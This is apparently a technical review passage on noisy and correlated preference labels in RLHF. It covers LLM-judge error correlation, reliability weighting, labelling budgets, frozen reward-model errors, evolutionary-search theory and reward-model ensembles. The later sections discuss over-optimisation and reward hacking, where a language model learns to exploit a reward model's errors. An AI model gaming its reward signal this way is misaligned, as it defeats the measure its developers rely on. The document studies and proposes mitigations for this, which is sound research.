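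For each of the 36 pairs of models, Kohli computed the correlation between the two models' errors across all items. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.391. By Kish's formula, five judges count as 1.96 independent ones, and all nine count as only 2.18 (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31).

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but independently. A majority of the simulated judges was right on 94% of items. The real panel was right on 72%, almost the same as the best single judge. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

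Unrelated judges can err on the same items because those items are hard, but Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap to this. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, which doesn't identify items that are hard for language models and easy for people.

Kohli repeated the study on three more datasets. One of them, RewardBench, is close to preference training because the judges choose the better of two responses.

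| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI-MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| ChaosNLI-SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| ChaosNLI-AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Dawid–Skene estimation, which infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI, about a tenth of the gap there. Weights that also account for the correlations between judges gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Using only the best judge worked better on three of the four datasets, but a developer needs correct answers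 to identify that judge.

Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either, because their errors still had a correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. In six of nine cases, removing a judge made the panel more accurate.

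Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people gave the panel's answer. The nine models are also older than the best current ones, and Kohli acknowledges that future models may be less correlated.

### Evidence on human raters

People appear to err more independently than these models. Kohli sampled ten human labels for each item and found that they were equivalent to 5.8 independent labels on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By Kish's formula, these figures imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Nine people would then count as 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent raters, roughly twice as many as nine models.

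The comparison favours the human raters, because the correct answer is the majority label of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct. Kohli also sampled from the totals for each item and treated the annotators as exchangeable. Real raters who share a vendor and a training course could be considerably more correlated. Judging whether one sentence implies another is also a different task from choosing the better of two essays.

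*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* states that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Measuring it would require several ratings of each comparison, a record of who gave them and a correct answer to check them against. Few public datasets meet even the first two conditions. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of raters in four datasets but could use only two, because PRISM has a single rater for each conversation and HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters.

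Correlations between ratings are easier to find than correlations between errors, but they can't be used as values of ρ. Two people who both recognise good responses will give correlated ratings even if their errors are unrelated. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), the scores that three people gave to the output of eight systems had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.18. Correlations this low could mean that the raters made independent errors, or that they were judging different things.

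Jha's main dataset, MultiPref, comes closer, because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. If every comparison has a right answer, then in each of those cases either both experts or both crowd workers made the same mistake.

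That looks like evidence of correlated errors, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose four independent raters each err with probability 0.18 and never answer "tie". Among the comparisons in which both pairs agree internally, the pairs would still choose opposite winners in

$$\frac{2 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18^2}{(0.82^2+0.18^2)^2} \approx 8.8\%$$

of cases. Another of Jha's findings is harder to explain by random error. The two groups' majority labels differed about as often when the models that wrote the responses were far apart in quality (51%) as when they were close (48%), although random mistakes should be rarer on clear cases. The groups may therefore apply different standards. But a better model doesn't write the better response every time, so a large gap between two models doesn't guarantee an easy comparison.

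The value of ρ for human preference labels is therefore uncertain. The range of 0.08 to 0.16 from sentence judgements is a reasonable starting point, but a developer who uses a single vendor should probably assume a higher value.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Raters also differ in skill, so a developer might get more from a panel by giving the better ones more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979 that needs no correct answers. Applied to preference labels, it works as follows:

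1. Take the majority label of each comparison as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each rater, work out how often they answered "A", "B" or "tie" when the guessed truth was A, and do the same for B and for ties. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use all the matrices to calculate how probable each possible truth is for every comparison.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, and repeat until the numbers settle.

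Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. For a comparison in which rater j gave label y_j,

$$P(\text{truth}=t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where π_t is the overall share of comparisons whose truth is t, and C is the probability that rater j gives this label when the truth is t. Suppose A and B are equally common and there are no ties. One rater is right 90% of the time and says A, while two others are right 60% of the time and say B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore the true winner with probability 80%, although B has the majority.

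Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested this approach on MultiPref, whose labels come from 227 people. They used the estimated truths as training labels and dropped the comparisons whose most probable truth was a tie. Among the remaining comparisons, they gave more weight to those whose raters agreed more, counting reliable raters more heavily. At their setting, an evenly split comparison has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88. They then trained models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model using preference labels without a separate reward model.

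The table shows Llama-3-8B's win rates against a fixed reference model on two automatic benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for response length.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Equal votes, weighted by agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 37.5% | 45.4% |
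| Dawid–Skene, weighted by agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, not the weights. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so some of the gain may have come from removing more of the disputed comparisons rather than from better identifying skilled raters. Removing the labels that raters were least confident about produced half of the gain on Arena-Hard but little of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the AlpacaEval 2 result by one point and lowered the Arena-Hard result by one. Huang and colleagues also report improvements on HelpSteer2, but there they had to use each annotation's position in the file in place of the rater's identity.

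The method also needs enough labels from each person. On MultiPref, the few raters with very low reliability scores had mostly labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when the total number of comparisons was small, adding model judges could make the final ranking worse, because each judge contributed too few votes. With many comparisons, adding judges improved the ranking.

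Reliability weighting does not fix correlated errors. The product in step 3 is correct only if raters err independently given the true answer. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, but two of them always give the same answer and the third errs independently. The two matching raters form the majority in every comparison, so the first guess is always their answer and step 2 estimates their reliability as 100%. The third rater agrees with them in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons and gets a reliability of 68%. Step 3 then confirms the first guess, so these estimates never change. This may be why Dawid–Skene estimation did worse than majority vote on Kohli's most correlated sentence dataset.

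### More ratings or more comparisons

A developer with a limited budget can buy further ratings of the same comparisons or rate new ones. Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, such as how strongly people prefer a new model to an old one. Preparing a comparison costs c₀, each rating costs c₁, and the developer collects k ratings for each of N comparisons. The total cost is B = N(c₀ + kc₁). If errors in different comparisons are unrelated, the variance of the overall average is the variance for one comparison divided by N. Replacing N with B/(c₀ + kc₁) gives

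$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,(c_0 + kc_1)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Only two terms of the expanded product depend on k. One, kc₁ρ, grows with the number of ratings, and the other, c₀(1 − ρ)/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of ratings is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If preparing a comparison costs as much as rating it once and ρ = 0.2, this gives a best number of two ratings per comparison. For the same budget, the variance is 10% lower with two ratings per comparison than with one, and 44% higher with nine than with one. If a comparison costs ten times as much to prepare as to rate, as a long expert task might, the best number rises to about six. If comparisons cost almost nothing to prepare, one rating each is best.

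Here ρ covers everything that ratings of the same comparison have in common. If the comparisons are a sample from a larger set, ρ includes real differences between comparisons as well as shared errors, which raises ρ and lowers the best number of ratings per comparison. Noise specific to each rater lowers ρ and makes repeated ratings more useful.

The calculation assumes that the errors raters share are specific to each comparison, so they average out over many comparisons. Jha's results suggest that this is only partly true. Experts and crowd workers often named different winners on MultiPref, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. The models' win rates still differed between the groups by up to 2.8 percentage points, and Jha estimates that differences of this size would almost certainly change the order of a list of 20 models. If raters share a preference that affects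 every comparison, such as one for longer answers, rating more comparisons does not remove the resulting error.

The formula is also about estimating an average, whereas a reward model has to learn which features of a response people value. Experiments on repeated labels point in different directions, and most of them don't use preference data:

- *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies labels of emotions in conversations. On its three datasets, a second additional label for an item brought 32% to 38% of the improvement in prediction that the first one did. In simulations with 15 different budgets, spreading labels over more items always beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.
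- Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers on poker hands and on images of handwritten digits with artificial label noise. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones.
- *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) analyses human ratings of safety and toxicity. It found that more ratings per item are an efficient way to establish a statistically significant difference between systems.

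The results for noisy digits agree with the formula, at least in direction, because independent noise lowers ρ. The safety study addresses a different question, whether a second group of raters would reach the same conclusion, and a developer needs to know how much raters vary to answer it. For ordinary preference data, where new comparisons are cheap and raters are moderately correlated, one to three ratings per comparison seems sensible. This range is an inference from the formula, and testing it directly would require training reward models on both kinds of dataset at equal cost.

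### Which comparisons to label, and how carefully

A developer can also choose more informative comparisons. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, had a language model write eight responses to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and sent only one pair for labelling. Training worked best when they chose the pair that was hardest for the model to separate, and worst when they chose the easiest. The labels came from a reward model that stood in for human raters and always gave the same label to the same pair. People are least consistent on close pairs, so the advantage could be smaller with human labels, and close pairs may most need a second rating.

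Another way to use the budget is to include more responses per prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used simulated noisy labels to study this choice for the datasets that developers use to test reward models. They measured how well a reward model's test score predicted the quality of a language model that relied on that reward model. At a fixed number of pairwise comparisons, testing on more responses per prompt improved the prediction when the language model picked the highest-scoring of several responses, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. Extra responses brought no significant advantage when the language model was trained with PPO.

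A developer can spend money on better labels instead of more labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares accurate labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best with budgets above that and up to $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best with larger budgets. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse a related choice between verified answers and cheaper judgements of which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the truth. They prove that the developer has to buy some verified answers, because without them the estimate does not converge to the right value, however many judgements the developer collects.

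Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public experiment on careful labelling for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human raters verified the labels on a small share under a strict protocol, and language models then judged further pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The last stage used only reward models and language models. About 26 million pairs passed.

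In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of the 16 million), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results again. Most of the rejected labels were probably wrong, because reversing them would not have helped if they had been right half of the time.

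Liu and colleagues also tested what makes human checking useful. Starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0, they had the same people check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What the raters had | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
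| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full checking protocol | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking is too small to mean much, because the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is well above that difference. In a separate comparison, checking by language models without human examples added 0.1 points.

None of these tests compared careful checking with repeated ratings, but there is reason to expect checking to do better, because it can remove errors that unaided raters share. In the treaty example, another unaided rater is likely to miss the wrong year, but a rater with a search engine can find it. In the earlier example with an error rate of 0.3 and varying difficulty, even an unlimited panel was wrong in 18% of cases. A single rater who used a search to reduce their error rate to 15% would be more accurate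 than any such panel.

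## When asking again returns the same error

People often change their answer when asked again, as they did in about a third of the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but a trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score each time. If it overrates a response by two points, it will overrate it by two points every time. Policy training can therefore expose a language model to the same errors repeatedly, even when the errors in the human labels used to train the reward model were independent.

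### How label noise becomes a fixed error

Suppose that in 60% of comparisons people prefer the answer that opens with a direct reply, and the training data contain 25 comparisons in which the two responses differ only in this way. On average, raters will choose the direct reply in 15 of them. But even if the raters are independent, there is a 15% chance that they will choose it in 12 or fewer. If they choose it in only 11, the Bradley–Terry formula gives direct replies a score gap of ln(11/14) = −0.24, although the true gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41.

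The 25 labels were separate draws, but training combined them into one number, and the reward model now lowers the score of every direct reply. Scoring a response again repeats the penalty. A new batch of labels would probably correct the error, because it arose by chance and not from the raters' beliefs.

### OneMax with a fixed error at every string

*Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) analyses frozen errors on OneMax. Before the search starts, every string receives its own random error, and each evaluation of that string returns its number of ones plus the same error. Averaging repeated evaluations therefore does not reduce the error. Exact copies of the parent protect the (1+λ) EA against fresh noise, but they don't help here because they all have the parent's score.

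The simplest algorithm in the paper is a local search that flips one random bit per round and keeps the child if it scores at least as well as its parent. It soon gets stuck because it tends to accept strings with lucky errors, and the next child then has to match an inflated score. In one of the paper's experiments, the errors followed a geometric distribution with variance 5, so the chance that an error reaches a given value is about 64% of the chance that it reaches the value one point lower. With this distribution, the errors of accepted children exceed the minimum needed for acceptance by 1.8 points on average. A child with one more 1-bit than its parent can be accepted with an error one point lower, so if it is accepted, its error is on average 0.8 points higher than its parent's. A child with one fewer 1-bit needs an error at least one point higher, so if it is accepted, its error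 is on average 2.8 points higher.

By this rough calculation, a search that starts from a 1,000-bit string with 500 ones will have gained only about nine ones after some 20 accepted moves, and its error will be about 30 points above the lowest possible value. Fewer than 0.2% of strings with such a large error have a neighbour that scores at least as well, so the search is almost certainly over.

Friedrich and colleagues prove that with geometric errors, local search very probably accepts at most log² n moves, or about 48 for n = 1,000, no matter how long it runs. The (1+1) EA has the same limit over any polynomial number of rounds, but they prove this only for somewhat larger errors because this algorithm can flip several bits at once.

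The proof for Gaussian errors uses the fact that local search gets stuck at a string that outscores all n of its neighbours. If the errors are large compared with the value of a single bit, this happens at a given string with a probability of order 1/n, roughly the chance that its error is the largest of n + 1. Local search has to pass through a number of levels proportional to n on the way from half ones to three quarters ones, so there is a constant probability that it gets stuck at one of them.

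The compact genetic algorithm, which stores a probability for each bit and draws two new strings in every round, does much better. The proof shows that it almost never draws the same string twice. If a bit's stored probability of being a one is p at the first draw and q at the second, the two draws agree on that bit with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Multiplying this over all n bits gives the probability that the two strings are identical. If no stored probability is below 1/4 and their average is at most 1 − ε, the product is at most e^(−εn/2). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10⁻²². A million draws form about 500 billion pairs, and the probability that any pair matches is still less than one in a billion.

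An algorithm that never evaluates the same string twice gets a new error with each evaluation, so it makes no difference whether the errors are frozen. The earlier theorem for fresh Gaussian noise then applies with the same condition on K, and the algorithm reaches n(1 − ε) ones in polynomial time for any constant ε > 0. The proof can't cover the remaining ones, because an algorithm close to the all-ones string draws the same few strings repeatedly.

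In experiments on strings of n = 100 to 1,000 bits, with n² rounds and errors of variance 5, the compact genetic algorithm always found the optimum. Local search and the (1+1) EA started with 50% ones, never got beyond 60%, and did worse than drawing strings at random.

### Discarding the parent

Even a few errors that persist on re-evaluation can trap an algorithm that keeps its parent. In *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) gave most strings their correct score but added a bonus to a small random share of them. The bonus varied between strings but stayed the same each time a string was evaluated. The (1+λ) EA eventually lands on one of these false optima. It could leave by finding a string with enough extra ones, but it usually first finds another false optimum with a slightly larger bonus. The new one is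 harder to leave and typically has fewer ones.

If all the bonuses are equal, the algorithm can't move from one bonus to a higher one, and keeping the parent slows the search by at most a factor of order n log n. But if their sizes are random, the time to get close to the optimum grows faster than any polynomial in n for Gaussian bonuses, and as an exponential of some power of n for exponentially distributed ones.

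The (1,λ) EA, which always discards its parent, needs only on the order of n log n evaluations to reach a target slightly below the optimum. It leaves a false optimum as soon as a round produces no copy of the parent and no other false optimum. About 37% of children are copies, so the chance that a round has none is about 1% with ten children and 0.01% with 20. Copies protect a good string when the noise is fresh at each evaluation, but here they keep the algorithm at a false optimum, so a larger offspring population can make it less robust.

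### Sorting when comparisons cannot be repeated

Preference labels are comparisons, and theorists have also studied frozen errors in comparisons. The standard problem is to sort n items when each comparison between two of them is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated, the exact order can be recovered. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, describe a simple method that repeats every comparison on the order of log n times and takes the majority. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, determined how many comparisons the best possible method needs. With an error rate of 10%, it needs about 2.28 n log₂ n, or roughly 23,000 for 1,000 items, compared with 10,000 when every comparison is correct.

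If repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, no method can reliably recover the exact order. Two neighbours in the true order have the same expected results against every other item, so only their direct comparison can distinguish them, and it may be wrong. A list of 1,000 items splits into 500 separate pairs of neighbours. At an error rate of 10%, about 50 of these pairs have a wrong comparison that no other evidence can correct.

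Items further apart are much easier to order. Suppose nine items lie between A and B. Comparing each of them with A and with B, and comparing A with B directly, gives 19 comparisons. Their errors are independent because they involve different pairs. With p = 0.1, the direct comparison alone is wrong 10% of the time, whereas the majority of all 19 is wrong about four times in a million. A real algorithm must also use the same faulty comparisons to work out which items lie between A and B.

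*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for error rates below 25%. Its algorithm places every item within order log n positions of its true rank, and the total displacement is of order n. The paper proves that no algorithm can do better on either measure. The algorithm runs in order n log n time, the same as sorting without errors. An earlier method had achieved the same accuracy, but the proven upper bound on its running time was n to the power of about 270,000 at an error rate of 10%.

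A similar idea works for finding the best response. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a set of responses in which every pair has been compared exactly once, with random Bradley–Terry errors that cannot be redrawn. Each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the expected gap in quality between the top-scoring response and the truly best one shrinks to zero. Wrong labels do not have to be collected again if there are enough other labels with unrelated errors.

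They also tested frozen label noise on actual reward models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled 300,000 pairs of responses. The labels were drawn at random once and then held fixed, and 33.6% of them contradicted the large model's own ranking. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still led to better responses as the dataset grew, in roughly the same pattern as with correct labels. The improvement grew very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the achievable gain by only 37%.

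### Over-optimisation of reward models

GRPO, like the compact genetic algorithm, keeps no candidates and seldom sees the same long response twice, but this probably doesn't protect it from frozen errors. The proof for OneMax assumes that similar strings have unrelated errors, whereas a reward model bases its scores on features that many responses share. If it overrates one response, it probably overrates others like it, so new responses bring the same error back. This is an inference from the theorem, but it fits what happens when a language model trains against a reward model for too long.

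The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. As a language model improved its score from a small reward model, its gold score first rose and then fell, a decline known as over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation occurs in RLHF, in DPO and when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many responses.

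For that last method, called best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the probabilities of responses from the language model's original ones. The KL divergence is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

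The gold model's labels contained no noise, so all the errors came from the small reward models and their limited training data. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Some of the lost quality is easy to explain. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If a response scores x points above average, its expected quality is above average by only

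$$x \cdot \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. Scoring without error would raise that average quality to 2.5. Half of the apparent gain is luck, for the same reason that noise inflates the score of the best of λ children.

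This kind of error makes selection less effective, but it can't make quality fall, because under the formula a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution. Another possible cause is errors tied to a recognisable feature of the response that the language model can learn to produce.

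Aouad and colleagues studied how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the gain from selection is limited by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For best-of-n, the useful number of candidates grows at least in proportion to √M and at most in proportion to M. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer could usefully choose from about three to ten times as many responses. Searching beyond the useful number adds risk but no expected benefit.

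### Ensembles of reward models

Since one reward model can't give a second opinion, the nearest equivalent of resampling is to train several and combine their scores. The example of the best of 100 responses shows what this could achieve if quality and each model's error both have variance 1:

| Responses scored by | Variance of the error | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One model, once or many times | 1 | 1.77 |
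| Mean of five models, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.98 |
| Mean of unlimited models, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Mean of five models, independent errors | 0.2 | 2.29 |
| A perfect scorer | 0 | 2.51 |

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind with language models. They trained ensembles of five reward models on labels from a gold model, either clean or with 25% reversed. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

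Apart from the mean, they tried two more cautious ways of combining scores. One takes the lowest of the five, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

Suppose the five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.8. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.8, because one model overrates it. The second has the higher lowest score, 2.8 to 2, and the higher penalised score with λ = 0.5, 2.8 to 1. In the experiment with noisy labels, using the mean still led to over-optimisation in best-of-n, but using the lowest or penalised score did not. In PPO training, preventing over-optimisation with either of those two scores also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

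All five models learned from the same labels, but each was trained on them in a different order and with a different random starting point for the final layer. An ensemble like this can average out errors caused by those random differences, but not errors caused by wrong labels, because every member learned from them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better if their members had differed since the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than if they differed only in the later fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model exploits a reward model's errors, because the members still made similar mistakes.

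According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), averaging reward models whose errors cancel leads training towards the policy that is best for the true reward. If the models share a bias, training converges just as reliably to the policy that is best for their biased average.

A shared error also leaves no trace in the scores. If five models all overrate a response by two points, their scores are the same as for a response that really is two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so low disagreement is no guarantee of accuracy. They also show that the expected overrating of the winner, apart from any constant offset, is at most

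$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

where K is the number of candidates and v describes the spread of the ensemble's error. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 triples the logarithm, so v has to fall to a third to keep this limit the same. With independent errors, that takes three times as many reward models. With shared errors, it may be impossible.

Their experiment used existing reward models to score 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. Compared with using a single model, averaging five reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107 on the study's scale, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging five models picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement was not clearly better than averaging, unlike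 in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. This difference may not hold for stronger language models, because the one that produced the answers was right only 3% of the time.

### New labels during training

A developer can get a fresh evaluation by going back to the raters. In the best-of-100 example, the winner's score averages 3.5 and its quality averages 1.8. A new rating with an unrelated error would average 1.8, which would show that the reward model had overrated the response. Policy training shifts the language model towards responses that its reward model overrates, so labels on its current responses are the most likely to expose the errors that matter.

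Developers already use iterative RLHF, in which they repeat the whole training cycle several times and collect preferences on the newest responses each time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the Llama models as successful examples.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well iterated RLHF prevents over-optimisation. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, collecting labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, not from human raters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances when each round restarted from the original language model. Most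 of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, the model has four times as many labels as in the first, so part of the benefit probably comes from quantity. But a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first reward model had. This is good evidence that labels on current responses are more useful than the same number of labels on old ones.

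Combining the reward models from all rounds was less useful. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging did almost as well as pooling the labels.

Timing also matters, because an over-optimised language model is hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's language model, an over-optimised model did not recover, even with a new reward model. By then its responses were less varied, so the new reward model had a narrower range to score. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option, although it discards the progress of earlier rounds.

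New labels can also miss errors on responses that the language model rarely writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticises the usual practice of relying on the model's randomness to produce pairs of responses for labelling. If the reward model underrates a good kind of response, training makes that kind rarer, and raters may never see enough examples to correct the score. Some newer methods therefore add a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses.

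In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the new labels were correct by definition because they came from the gold model. Human raters would also correct the reward model's chance errors, but they would repeat their own systematic mistakes.

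## When the average judgement points the wrong way

Collecting more judgements brings their average closer to the raters' overall view, which helps only if that view is right. Evolutionary theory has an exact example of an average that favours the wrong candidate. Qian and colleagues studied the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes with one-bit noise at rate 1, where every evaluation scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped. With one evaluation per string, the expected runtime is exponential in n. Averaging 4n⁴ log(n)/15 evaluations makes it polynomial, but averaging n⁵ or more makes it exponential again.

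### Why more samples stop helping on LeadingOnes

The best string of eight bits, 11111111, has a fitness of 8. Because noise always flips one of its bits, the algorithm only ever sees scores from 0 to 7, and their average is 3.5. The string 11111110 has a fitness of 7. If noise flips one of its first seven bits, it scores between 0 and 6. If noise flips the last bit, the error repairs the string, which then scores 8. The average is

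$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4+5+6+8}{8} = 3.625$$

The worse string has the better average because an error can raise its score but can only lower the optimum's. The string 11111101 also averages 3.625. With n bits, the two corresponding near-optimal strings average 1/n more than the optimum.

Further from the optimum, the averages rank strings correctly. If a 100-bit string has k leading ones, then a zero, then only ones, its average is (99 − k)/100 points higher than that of a string of the same form with k − 1 leading ones. The difference is 0.49 points at k = 50 but only 0.01 at k = 98.

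A moderate number of samples works because chance can still reverse a comparison. At n = 100, the polynomial result requires well over 100 million evaluations of each string. That makes the averages accurate enough to keep the search moving upwards, but by a normal approximation the chance of reversing a gap of 0.01 is still above one in 10,000, so the algorithm can move from a near-optimal string to the optimum. With n⁵ evaluations, or ten billion, the chance of leaving the two near-optimal strings is at most of order e^(−n/2) per round, and e^(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²². Some runs reach the optimum without visiting either string. The proof guarantees only a chance of roughly 1/(n+1) of getting trapped, but trapped runs last so long that the average runtime is exponential.

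In this example, the average points the wrong way only when noise is extreme. A correct evaluation scores the optimum one point above 11…10, while a noisy one scores the optimum 1/n below 11…10 on average. At noise rate q, the optimum therefore has the lower average only if q/n > 1 − q, or equivalently q > n/(n+1). For 100 bits, more than 99% of evaluations must be noisy. At a rate of one half, the optimum keeps the higher average, and Qian and colleagues report that sampling makes the runtime polynomial.

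### When most raters choose the worse response

With human raters, a much lower overall error rate can be enough to make the average judgement point the wrong way on some comparisons, because their errors may be concentrated there. Suppose each rater errs with probability 0.2 on 80% of comparisons and 0.7 on the other 20%, where the worse response is more appealing. Each rater is then wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 30% of the time, the same error rate as in the earlier voting examples.

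If raters err independently within each comparison, a majority of k raters is wrong with probability

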